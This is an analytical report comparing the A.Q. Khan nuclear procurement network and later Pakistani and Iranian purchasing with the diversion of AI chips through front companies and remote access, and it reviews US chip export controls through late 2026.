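# Nuclear procurement networks as a precedent for buying AI chips through front companies

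## Background on front companies, centrifuges and AI chips

A front company is a firm that buys goods under its own name to hide the real buyer. States under trade controls have used such firms for half a century. In the best-known case, the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan bought centrifuge equipment abroad for his country's uranium programme and later ran a network that sold such equipment to other states. US and Taiwanese prosecutors now describe similar routes for AI chips, in which an intermediary signs the paperwork between a willing seller and a forbidden buyer. AI chips are the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence models, and the United States restricts their sale to China.

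### A licensed sale, and the place of the front company

Most exports need no government permission, but exporters must apply for a licence for sensitive ones. In the United States, whether an export needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the goods, and may not be the customer named on the order. Officials in other exporting countries consider much the same factors.

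In a hypothetical order, a trading house asks a vacuum pump maker in a European country for a quotation on forty pumps. The trading house is in another country and names a local coffee processor as the end user. The pumps could be used to freeze-dry coffee or in a uranium plant, so they are dual-use items, meaning products with both civilian and weapons-related uses. The trading house is an intermediary, a term that covers any trader, broker or freight firm between the maker and the final user. It may know nothing about the coffee processor beyond what it has read in an e-mail.

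The maker finds the pump on its government's control list and applies for a licence, attaching a statement in which the coffee processor describes the intended use and promises not to resell the pumps. Licensing officers check that the processor exists, consider whether a plant of that size needs forty pumps, and ask the intelligence services whether they know the name, then grant the licence. A freight firm collects the crates, customs officers compare the papers with the licence, and the pumps arrive. Months later, an official from the exporting country may visit the factory to see them at work. American officials call this visit an end-use check.

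Suppose instead that the coffee processor is a front company with a registered name and a bank account that does not process coffee, and that its owners want the pumps for an enrichment plant in a third country. The maker, the trading house and the licensing officers see the same documents as before, and nobody can tell from the form that the stated end user is false. Sending the pumps on to the enrichment plant is diversion, the movement of goods from the declared buyer or country to a forbidden one. Transshipment, the sending of goods through a third country on the way to their real destination, is an ordinary part of shipping, and large ports depend on it. It makes diversion easier because the goods change hands where officers of the exporting country have no powers.

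Interdiction means stopping a sale or shipment before the goods reach the end user. A sales manager at a pump maker might find an order odd and decline it, a licensing office might refuse it, or customs officers might hold the crates in port. Doubt about the customer is enough to refuse a sale, but seizing goods in port usually requires knowing which crate they are in.

Control lists don't cover every useful pump, so many governments add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. Front companies weaken this control because they exist to keep the exporter from knowing. A front company can also operate in the maker's own country, so that the maker sees a domestic sale that needs no export licence and the goods are exported unlawfully afterwards. US prosecutors allege an arrangement of this sort involving Janford Realtor,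 a Florida company that, according to Morrison Foerster, had no legitimate role in the chip industry.

### Gas centrifuges

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. Raising the share is called enrichment. Chemistry is of little help because the two isotopes react almost identically, but they differ slightly in weight, and a gas centrifuge uses that difference. It spins a gaseous uranium compound at high speed in a tall cylinder. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235.

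A single centrifuge raises the concentration of uranium-235 only slightly and handles very little gas. Engineers therefore pipe many centrifuges together in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Adding stages raises the final concentration, and adding machines to each stage increases the quantity produced. With early designs, several thousand machines have to run for about a year to turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb. The same machines can make reactor fuel, so a government can present an enrichment plant as civilian, and outsiders may argue for years about whether it is.

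A plant on that scale needs thousands of each part, plus spares for machines that break. Some parts, such as finished rotors, have almost no other use. Many more are ordinary industrial goods. Chemical plants use the valves and pressure gauges, aircraft makers use the high-strength metals, and factories of all kinds use vacuum pumps and the electrical drives that set the speed of motors. Nearly all buyers of these goods are civilian, so a seller can honestly believe that a particular buyer is too.

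### AI chips and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Manufacturers usually sell it inside a server, a rack-mounted computer that commonly holds eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory, cooling and network connections.

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would take centuries to do the arithmetic. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands or tens of thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results over fast links. Quantity matters, as it does with centrifuges, but a chip arrives as a finished, general-purpose product that is useful alone or in a server of eight, whereas a single centrifuge produces nothing that a weapons programme can use.

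AI chips vary in power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same total computing power. The American company Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. US regulators use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's calculation speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The main control applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is also high enough, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). The control also covers any computer that contains such a chip.

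The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or H200s. That is roughly 16,000 TPP a chip, more than three times the limit. The H200 is a later Nvidia model with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but larger, faster memory. It counts as about one H100-equivalent even though the extra memory makes it better at many tasks, so totals in H100-equivalents measure little besides arithmetic performance.

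### Nuclear supplier lists and national licences

The rules on nuclear goods rest on lists that exporting states agree among themselves. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its first list, from 1978, covers items specifically for nuclear use. Members export these only if the recipient accepts safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations. The group added a second list, for dual-use items, in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq found how much the country's secret weapons programme relied on industrial goods that the first list missed.

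The group leaves each member government to write the lists into national law, decide licence applications and prosecute offenders. Officials may therefore check exports of the same pump carefully in one country and show little interest in another. Governments outside the group, including Pakistan's, have no membership commitments, although a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to maintain export controls on such goods.

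### US chip controls since October 2022

The chip rules come mainly from the United States, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS also applies them abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, which fall under US law because their production depends on American technology. A controlled chip stays under that law after someone abroad builds it into a server (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026).

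The controls began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security later described their aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". A year later, officials changed the technical test from the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips to its performance density. They also extended licensing to 43 countries to counter transshipment, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

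In between, the United States relaxed its policy on the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Officials had reviewed applications to sell these to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice means refusal unless the applicant makes an unusual case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American users receive, an independent laboratory in the United States must check at least a sample of every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other jurisdictions. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, argued in the bureau's press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

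An exporter in the United States may get a licence to send an H200 to a customer in Shanghai. But under the January rule, anyone who ships the same chip to Shanghai from Malaysia, or exports it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, faces the presumption of denial. Whether a shipment of this class of chip counts as diversion therefore depends on the route and the buyer, not just the hardware.

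A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes. Lawyers call this remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had once advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS changed that position in a rule announced on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

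The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sites that share work over a network count together towards that threshold. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials consider diversion more likely. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), licensing previously applied to about 40 countries and to companies from China and the other embargoed states wherever they operated.

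| Transaction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip from the United States to an end user in China | Licence; case-by-case review, with conditions |
| More powerful chip to China | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Controlled chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence; case-by-case review; exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or parent if the seller reports the sale |
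| Controlled chip to a data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence; case-by-case review |
| Controlled chip to an unlisted country, for a buyer with no such owners or customers | Generally no licence |

The published summaries differ slightly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities, while the other law firms name only the five countries. A larger disagreement is over whether the older controls already covered remote use. BIS maintains in the rule's preamble that they covered a data centre if a Chinese company was the remote user of more than half its computing power, and Holland & Knight report that BIS advises violators to disclose their own violations. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Until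 this is settled, a Chinese model trained on rented Blackwell chips may be evidence of a breach or of a gap in the law.

### Who the buyers are

Nuclear front companies usually bought for a state weapons programme. These programmes were few, had no lawful supplier for what they wanted, and could wait years and pay well over the market price. Most demand for diverted chips, by contrast, appears to be commercial, coming from companies that want to train models and sell services and from the firms that rent computing power to them.

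The lawful side of that market is already large. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The article also reports an allegation by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. DePue made the allegation in a social media post and, as reported, it does not distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones.

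The contrast has limits, because middlemen in the nuclear trade also worked for money and a commercial data centre can serve an army, which is the stated reason for the chip controls. Still, a company that wants computing power can choose between a smuggled server, a rented one, a licensed H200 and a Chinese-made chip, so each change in the rules shifts demand among these options. A secret enrichment programme had no such alternatives. The equipment it bought also went to a small number of plants, which IAEA inspectors could ask to visit if the state had accepted safeguards. Diverted chips may end up with any of hundreds of companies, and no international inspectorate has a right to enter their data centres.

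## What inspectors and police established about the Khan network

Most public knowledge of A.Q. Khan's network comes from Libya, its most ambitious customer. Libya renounced nuclear weapons in December 2003 and let IAEA inspectors examine the machines, interview scientists and trace the payments. Police in Malaysia, South Africa and Europe questioned people who had made or shipped parts. Much less is known about the network's dealings with Iran and North Korea, and Pakistan did not let outside investigators question Khan.

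### From buying to selling

In the first half of the 1970s, Khan worked in Amsterdam for FDO, a technical firm that did development work for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium at Almelo in the Netherlands. He left for Pakistan around the end of 1975 and built up its centrifuge programme. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how he combined information he had stolen or otherwise acquired in Europe with goods from foreign suppliers, because Pakistan had too little industry to build centrifuges alone. David Albright, a physicist who had inspected Iraq's nuclear programme, and Corey Hinderstein worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research organisation in Washington.

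Some of the goods came from the Netherlands, which Khan had just left. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a declassified cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, reports on a Dutch export of 6,500 tubes that the Dutch government had linked to the case. A lawyer who had defended FDO recalled that investigators had also looked into parts the firm itself sent to Pakistan at Khan's request, while Khan was supposedly there on holiday. His recollection appears in the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into the treatment of a whistleblower at FDO.

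Iran became Khan's first major customer in 1987, when its relations with Pakistan were briefly warm. Iran told the IAEA that it took centrifuge designs and sample machines but declined items related to weapon components. A larger sale followed in 1994 and 1995. The main account is the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which relies largely on statements by B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. Tahir told the police that Khan had asked him to forward two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He said that he sent them from Dubai on an Iranian merchant ship, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases to an apartment Khan used.

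The machines were surplus because Pakistan had moved to a more advanced model. Albright and Hinderstein's earlier article, *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, puts the number at 500, some retired from Pakistan's programme and others made under contract. In a year, 500 machines could produce only about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb. Iran gained more from the drawings, which let its engineers skip many difficult research steps. By 1995 or 1996 it also had drawings of the advanced model.

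The evidence on North Korea is thin. Albright and Hinderstein judged that North Korea had received at least designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of potential suppliers. When they wrote, the North Korean government denied having a centrifuge programme, and the IAEA had no active investigation of Khan's dealings there. Khan had travelled to North Korea, and North Koreans visited his laboratories until at least 2001. Pakistani officials described the visits as cooperation on conventional weapons. Albright and Hinderstein report that Pakistan's government was more likely to have known about or approved North Korea's purchases than those of the other two main customers.

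Khan's network moved from buying to selling because it wanted to make a profit and keep its foreign suppliers in business. Khan also resented Western controls on nuclear technology and wanted Muslim countries to have it. The list of customers may be incomplete. Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, and reports that Egypt and Syria had turned down offers of help were still unverified in 2006.

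### One source of designs, many workshops

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the report that closed the Libyan investigation, IAEA inspectors concluded that the centrifuge know-how came from one source. Intermediaries delivered the equipment, coordinated the work and subcontracted the manufacturing to firms in other countries, so each workshop needed to know only how to make its own few parts.

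Albright and Hinderstein describe how parts usually reached Libya. The intermediaries chose a workshop for each part based on the materials and equipment needed to make it. The workshop imported what it lacked, made the part and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, the buyer's statement of who will use the goods. Workers there repacked the parts, which then went by ship to Libya. Evidence found in Libya at first pointed to about half a dozen key workshops. By 2008 the IAEA had listed 13 countries with firms or other bodies that had made or shipped equipment for the order: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

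| Place | Contribution to Libya's programme | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs, older machines, two samples of the advanced model | Libyan statements, interviews with network members, uranium traces on the equipment |
| Malaysia | Stationary metal parts | The workshop's delivery papers; marked boxes seized in Italy |
| Turkey | Motors and power supplies | Parts that reached Libya in 2004; Tahir's statements |
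| South Africa | Equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges and drawing it off | Containers found in a police raid; a manufacturer's admission |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and furnaces for a workshop in Libya | Equipment found in Libya; Tahir's statements |
| Dubai | Storage, repacking and onward shipment | Delivery papers; interviews with network members |

The network's intermediaries found weak points both inside and outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Turkey and South Africa were members, which helped the network because firms there could import from other member states with almost no check on the end use. Malaysia was not a member, and its officials had little experience of nuclear goods and little reason to question a machine shop's exports.

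Malaysian police believed that some suppliers, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, understood that the parts could be for centrifuges. Others did not, because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment equipment. In South Africa, Johan Meyer of Tradefin Engineering admitted to prosecutors that he had known his equipment was for an enrichment plant.

Tahir described a loose network without a rigid hierarchy. He had an interest in saying so, since investigators regarded him as the chief organiser and "money man" of the sales to Iran and Libya. But Representative Ed Royce also said, at the US House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), that members outside Pakistan had acted with some autonomy. Tahir's career suggests how such a group could grow without much planning. He took over his family's Dubai trading firm in 1985,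 won contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory, and met European middlemen who were already supplying it.

### The Libyan order

Libya took more than a decade to become a serious customer. Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered centrifuge technology, but the official thought that Libya lacked the industry and trained people to use it. Talks between 1989 and 1991 led to an agreement, and in January 1991 Libya received drawings and some components, which its officials thought were poor value. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment and received some of it, so the intermediaries evidently passed some of Libya's undelivered goods to Iran.

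Contacts resumed in 1995. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type and components for 200 more. Its engineers first ran a single machine successfully in October 2000, and late that year they began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. When Libya moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002, it had not completed any of the cascades or enriched any uranium.

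The IAEA established that Libya received two centrifuges of the advanced model in September 2000, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000, together with the piping, vacuum equipment and electrical drives to run them. Albright and Hinderstein count about 100 components in each centrifuge, so the order came to about a million parts. They calculated that a plant of that size could make enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year.

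Albright and Hinderstein date this order to the late 1990s. The IAEA's later date deserves more weight, because its inspectors had two more years of interviews and could compare Libya's statements with payment and shipping papers. The two dates may partly reflect different stages of the same deal, since Tahir recalled that Libyan representatives asked Khan for centrifuges at a 1997 meeting in Istanbul.

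In December 2002, Libya began receiving large quantities of components for 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but none were rotating parts. Without the rotor, the cylinder that spins the gas, the casings, pumps and motors around it cannot enrich uranium. Libya therefore could not complete a single centrifuge from what it had been sent.

The gap may exist because rotors were too difficult to make or because the programme ended before they were due. There is more evidence for the first reason. Tradefin had tried to make rotors and failed, and in October 2004 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, summarising a report by Albright's institute, wrote that the network seemed to have had trouble finding a workshop to make them. At that time, investigators had not identified any workshop with a contract for the most sensitive rotor parts. That does not prove that nobody made any. Albright and Hinderstein warned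 that factories might have produced components that never reached Libya and perhaps went to unknown customers.

Libya had also ordered a manufacturing centre, code-named Workshop 1001, equipped mostly with European machine tools. The original plan was to make spare or additional centrifuges there, but Libya might have had to use the workshop to make any parts the network could not supply. In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network, so they did not treat the missing rotors as a permanent obstacle.

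### SCOPE and the Dubai route

The best-documented workshop is Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), in the Malaysian town of Shah Alam. It had about 30 permanent staff and belonged to Scomi Group, an oil services company in which the prime minister's son had a stake. Tahir approached it in 2001 with an order he said was for oil and gas equipment. The contract was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time.

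Tahir also provided a technical consultant, a Swiss engineer named Urs Tinner, who worked full time at the factory from April 2002. Staff told the police that Tinner took back his drawings when a component was finished and deleted the copies on the factory's computers. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this explanation. He left in October 2003 and, according to the police, took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

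SCOPE bought its metal from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and the police noted that the metal was not a controlled item. The factory's records show that it made 14 types of component, though the police report elsewhere gives the number as 12. SCOPE sent the components to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya. Its files listed Aryash as the customer, and only Tahir and Tinner were said to know of any onward shipment. Aryash therefore acted as a front company in this sale.

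SCOPE admitted making the parts but denied knowing their destination. According to an agency report in Dawn, it said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industries. The police accepted this and cleared the company. Officials at Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Board examined photographs of the seized parts and could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge, which lends the denial some support. The officials thought the parts could fit many industrial or household devices, and that anyone judging their purpose would first have to know about the network.

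There are also reasons to be cautious about the police report. The police were investigating a company with ties to the prime minister's family, and they relied heavily on Tahir. Their report argues at length that Malaysia had broken no treaty, which is a political matter more than a police one. Reuters reported, in a story Dawn ran as *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004), that the published copy had handwritten additions and sentences blanked out with correction fluid. Albright and Hinderstein also thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the scheme, but they drew on the police investigation, so their view is not independent confirmation.

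Laboratory results and later interviews provide a partial check on Tahir's account. Based on what he told them, the police wrote that Pakistan had sent enriched uranium to Libya in about 2001. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) reports that inspectors sampled the cylinders Libya had received and found natural uranium in two and depleted uranium in the other. Depleted uranium has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Tahir also dated Libya's approach to Khan to 1997, 13 years after their first known meeting, though he may not have known about the earlier contacts. His statements are more useful on deliveries he arranged himself, where investigators could compare them with papers and seized goods.

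### Warnings from 1975 to 1983

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, was the first person known to have raised the alarm about Khan. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year, told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior accepts that he made these calls but could not determine whether he named Khan. In September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left, Veerman described his suspicions in detail at a meeting with the parent company's management and an officer of the Dutch security service.

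In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. Security officers who interviewed him a year later recorded his claim that a director had wanted to burn the letter because it would endanger the company if the police got it. In 1986 the national ombudsman found that the dismissal was not directly connected with the information he had given the security service. In July 2020, however, the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found it plausible that he had lost his job at FDO because of his warnings.

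Some of Veerman's later claims lack support. He estimated that the security service and police had questioned him about 30 times, but the service's file contains evidence of three conversations with its officers. The Dutch Socialist Party wrote in *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) that he had been arrested and interrogated for three days, but the ministry found only a summons to testify on a single day in February 1983. These doubts do not change the fact that the company and the security service had a detailed warning in 1976, early in Pakistan's buying campaign. Acting on it then could not have recovered what Khan had taken with him, but it might have alerted suppliers.

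The affair became public in 1979, when the German television channel ZDF reported on Khan's work in the Netherlands. According to Hansard (1980), the British parliamentary record, the MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch government had taken four years to tell Britain, its partner in Urenco, about the security breach. She replied that she had made her concern very clear to the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch government sent a report to its parliament in February 1980 and expressed deep regret. As quoted by Kernenergie in Nederland, an archive of the Dutch anti-nuclear movement, the report stated that officials could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. The Dutch parliament had received an adapted version of the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979), and the original became public only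 in December 2005.

Even fewer records survive from the Dutch criminal case against Khan. Archivists have the record of the hearing and the judgment of November 1983, but the case file has disappeared. The state archives inspectorate thought officials had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it.

### Intelligence, the BBC China and Libya's disclosure

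US and other intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, at first as a buyer. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues published articles on centrifuges that included information Western governments treated as secret, which may have served as advertising. A much clearer sign that he was selling came in 1995, when UN inspectors found documents at the farm of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had defected from Iraq. One, an intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990, summarised a meeting with an intermediary who claimed to represent Khan. The man had offered a weapon design and help with enrichment, and said that Khan would obtain materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai.

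Iraqi nuclear officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but told inspectors they never received one. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any offer. The memo was second-hand evidence of what one intermediary had claimed, and the IAEA had not resolved the matter when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. But the seller, range of goods and Dubai route described in the memo all reappeared in the Libyan case, and inspectors had the memo eight years before the authorities stopped a shipment.

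By the late 1990s intelligence agencies also had indications of sales to Iran and North Korea. When American officials raised Khan's activities, Pakistan usually denied them. The United States could not or would not produce enough evidence to change that, and it had other priorities in its dealings with Pakistan. By 2000, according to Albright and Hinderstein, US intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. Separately, IAEA inspectors saw Iran's centrifuges for the first time in February 2003 and recognised a Dutch design with distinctive changes.

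In early October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies worked with German and Italian authorities to divert the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials removed five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai. The containers held centrifuge parts in wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo. The quantities listed by the Malaysian police add up to 25,442 parts, about 2.5 per cent of the million that Libya needed. Albright and Hinderstein put SCOPE's share of the order at 15 per cent, or about 150,000 parts, so the seized boxes held about a sixth of what SCOPE was due to supply.

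The operation missed other goods. According to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, parts assembled in Turkey reached Libya through Dubai in March 2004, four months after weapons inspections began in Libya. Libya told the IAEA, which had the container shipped out of the country. Accounts of the journey differ. Albright and Hinderstein write that Turkish parts were aboard the BBC China when officials searched it. Tahir also claimed that one Turkish consignment was on the ship, and said he sent another through Dubai two weeks after the seizure. In both accounts, the authorities knew about the Malaysian boxes but not the Turkish ones.

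The seizure was valuable mainly as evidence, because it gave governments physical proof of a secret Libyan programme and led them back to a factory. On 10 November 2003 officers from the CIA and MI6 told Malaysian police about Tahir, SCOPE and the boxes, and the police began investigating. On 19 December Libya announced it would give up its weapons programme. The order of events does not prove that the seizure caused this decision. The disclosure that followed produced most of the detailed evidence about the network.

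Pakistan's government at first resisted arresting Khan, whom most Pakistanis regarded as a national hero. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, later recalled telling President Pervez Musharraf in early 2004 that Washington would make its information public within weeks. Pakistan then took Khan into custody. In February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and was conditionally pardoned and placed under house arrest.

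### Prosecutions and the limits of access

Few trials followed the confession. By 2006 Pakistan had detained several people but prosecuted none. Malaysia arrested Tahir in May 2004, but by early 2005 it had made no charges public and was still refusing the IAEA access to him. An official statement on his case, reported by the Taipei Times (2008), did not make clear whether investigators had found him innocent. In September 2004 South African police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found parts of a two-storey steel gas-handling system, packed in 11 freight containers for Libya. The system was designed to serve 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. German police arrested Tinner the following month.

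Representative Gary Ackerman, who chaired the 2007 hearing, counted at least 30 companies and middlemen in ten countries and complained that only a handful of people faced criminal charges. He was a critic of the Bush administration's policy, but Albright and Hinderstein had already found that many cases were slow to start and some were difficult to prove. Prosecutors in one country were sometimes unaware of evidence about their own citizens that investigators had found in another. Early reports of the BBC China seizure also seem to have alerted members of the network that governments had discovered them, and some are suspected of destroying records. Several cases in Europe and South Africa were still unfinished at the time of the hearing, so Ackerman's count was not final.

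Khan claimed that he had acted alone, without the knowledge of current or past Pakistani governments. Many experts doubted this. Pakistan gave foreign governments and the IAEA some information, supplied centrifuge components for testing and let the agency send Khan written questions, but it did not let outsiders interview him. Investigators therefore could not question him in person about state involvement, as they had questioned Libya's officials. In 2007, members of Congress were still hearing conflicting theories, some that Khan was a front for the government's own buying and others that he was working only for profit. The public evidence shows that he used state property, including retired centrifuges, but not who approved it.

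### What the IAEA could not reconstruct

Libya's first account, in December 2003, was also incomplete. It dated the revived centrifuge programme to 1995 and left out more than a decade of earlier contacts with Khan. IAEA inspectors learned of these only because members of the network told them in early 2007, and Libya then supplied the missing history. Crail, in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, an article on the IAEA's findings, did not see the omissions as an attempt to preserve a weapons capability.

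The inspectors used two phrases to grade what Libya told them. They called a statement "consistent" if it agreed with their own findings and all the other information they had, and "not inconsistent" if they had too little information to confirm it but nothing credible against it. They called Libya's account of the advanced centrifuges and their delivery "consistent", with support from equipment, uranium traces, interviews, and payment and shipping papers. They called its account of the 1991 agreement, for which Libya had few documents, "not inconsistent". Officials said the files had been lost because of repeated reorganisations.

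By the time of the IAEA's September 2008 report, inspectors had traced the route of roughly two tonnes of uranium gas that Libya bought through the network, but not its origin. They compared the impurities in it with historical records and found no match. They also could not find the source of some smaller uranium samples. Libya named the supplier, but authorities in the country where the company claimed to be based replied that the labels were false.

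Libya had also bought plans for fuel and plutonium facilities in the 1980s through a different intermediary. Inspectors tracked down engineers who had drawn the plans. The engineers had known that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. Gaps in the numbering of the boxes suggested that some documents were missing.

Copies of the network's centrifuge designs were harder to deal with than the machines. Inspectors could count and remove Libya's machines, and the United States shipped them out of the country in January 2004. But the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. Albright and Hinderstein thought that the network's drawings and manufacturing instructions had been the key to its success, and that hidden copies could become the core of another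 network.

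## What court files and trade records show about Pakistani and Iranian purchasing

Pakistan and Iran kept buying dual-use items abroad after Khan's confession in 2004, through traders who had no known part in his network. Neither government opened its purchasing to inspectors as Libya had, so investigators relied on shipping data, company registers, seized goods, bank reports and criminal cases.

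### Asher Karni and the switches for Pakistan

At least one other Pakistani buyer was active before A.Q. Khan's network collapsed. In the summer of 2003, Humayun Khan, an Islamabad businessman with no known family tie to A.Q. Khan, was trying to buy 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer. Hospitals use these fast high-voltage switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also help set off a nuclear weapon. Humayun Khan ordered them through Asher Karni, an Israeli electronics trader in Cape Town, who bought them through a company in New Jersey. The papers named a South African hospital as the end user, although a hospital would normally need only a few.

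An anonymous informant in South Africa told US officials about the order. The officials had the manufacturer disable the first 66 switches, then let the shipment leave and tracked it to Cape Town and on through Dubai to Pakistan. This gave investigators evidence against the buyer as well as the seller, while seizing the crate in the United States would have proved little more than a false statement about a hospital.

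Federal agents arrested Karni at the start of 2004, when he flew to Denver for a family holiday. He pleaded guilty and cooperated, and in August 2005 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison for selling restricted equipment to companies in Pakistan and India. Prosecutors also charged Humayun Khan, who denied wrongdoing and stayed in Pakistan. The case never made clear who in Pakistan would have used the switches.

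### Front companies that replaced one another

After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US Commerce Department put nearly 100 Pakistani organisations, most of them state-controlled, on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American goods to anyone on this list. From 2014 the department also listed private trading and freight companies that bought for those organisations.

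In March 2020 the department listed Pegasus, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates. It alleged that Pegasus had tried to obtain American goods for Pakistani nuclear activities outside IAEA safeguards, had falsified documents, and had misled officials during an end-use check. On the same day the department listed NESTACC, a company in Islamabad, for contributing to those activities, but it did not connect the two companies.

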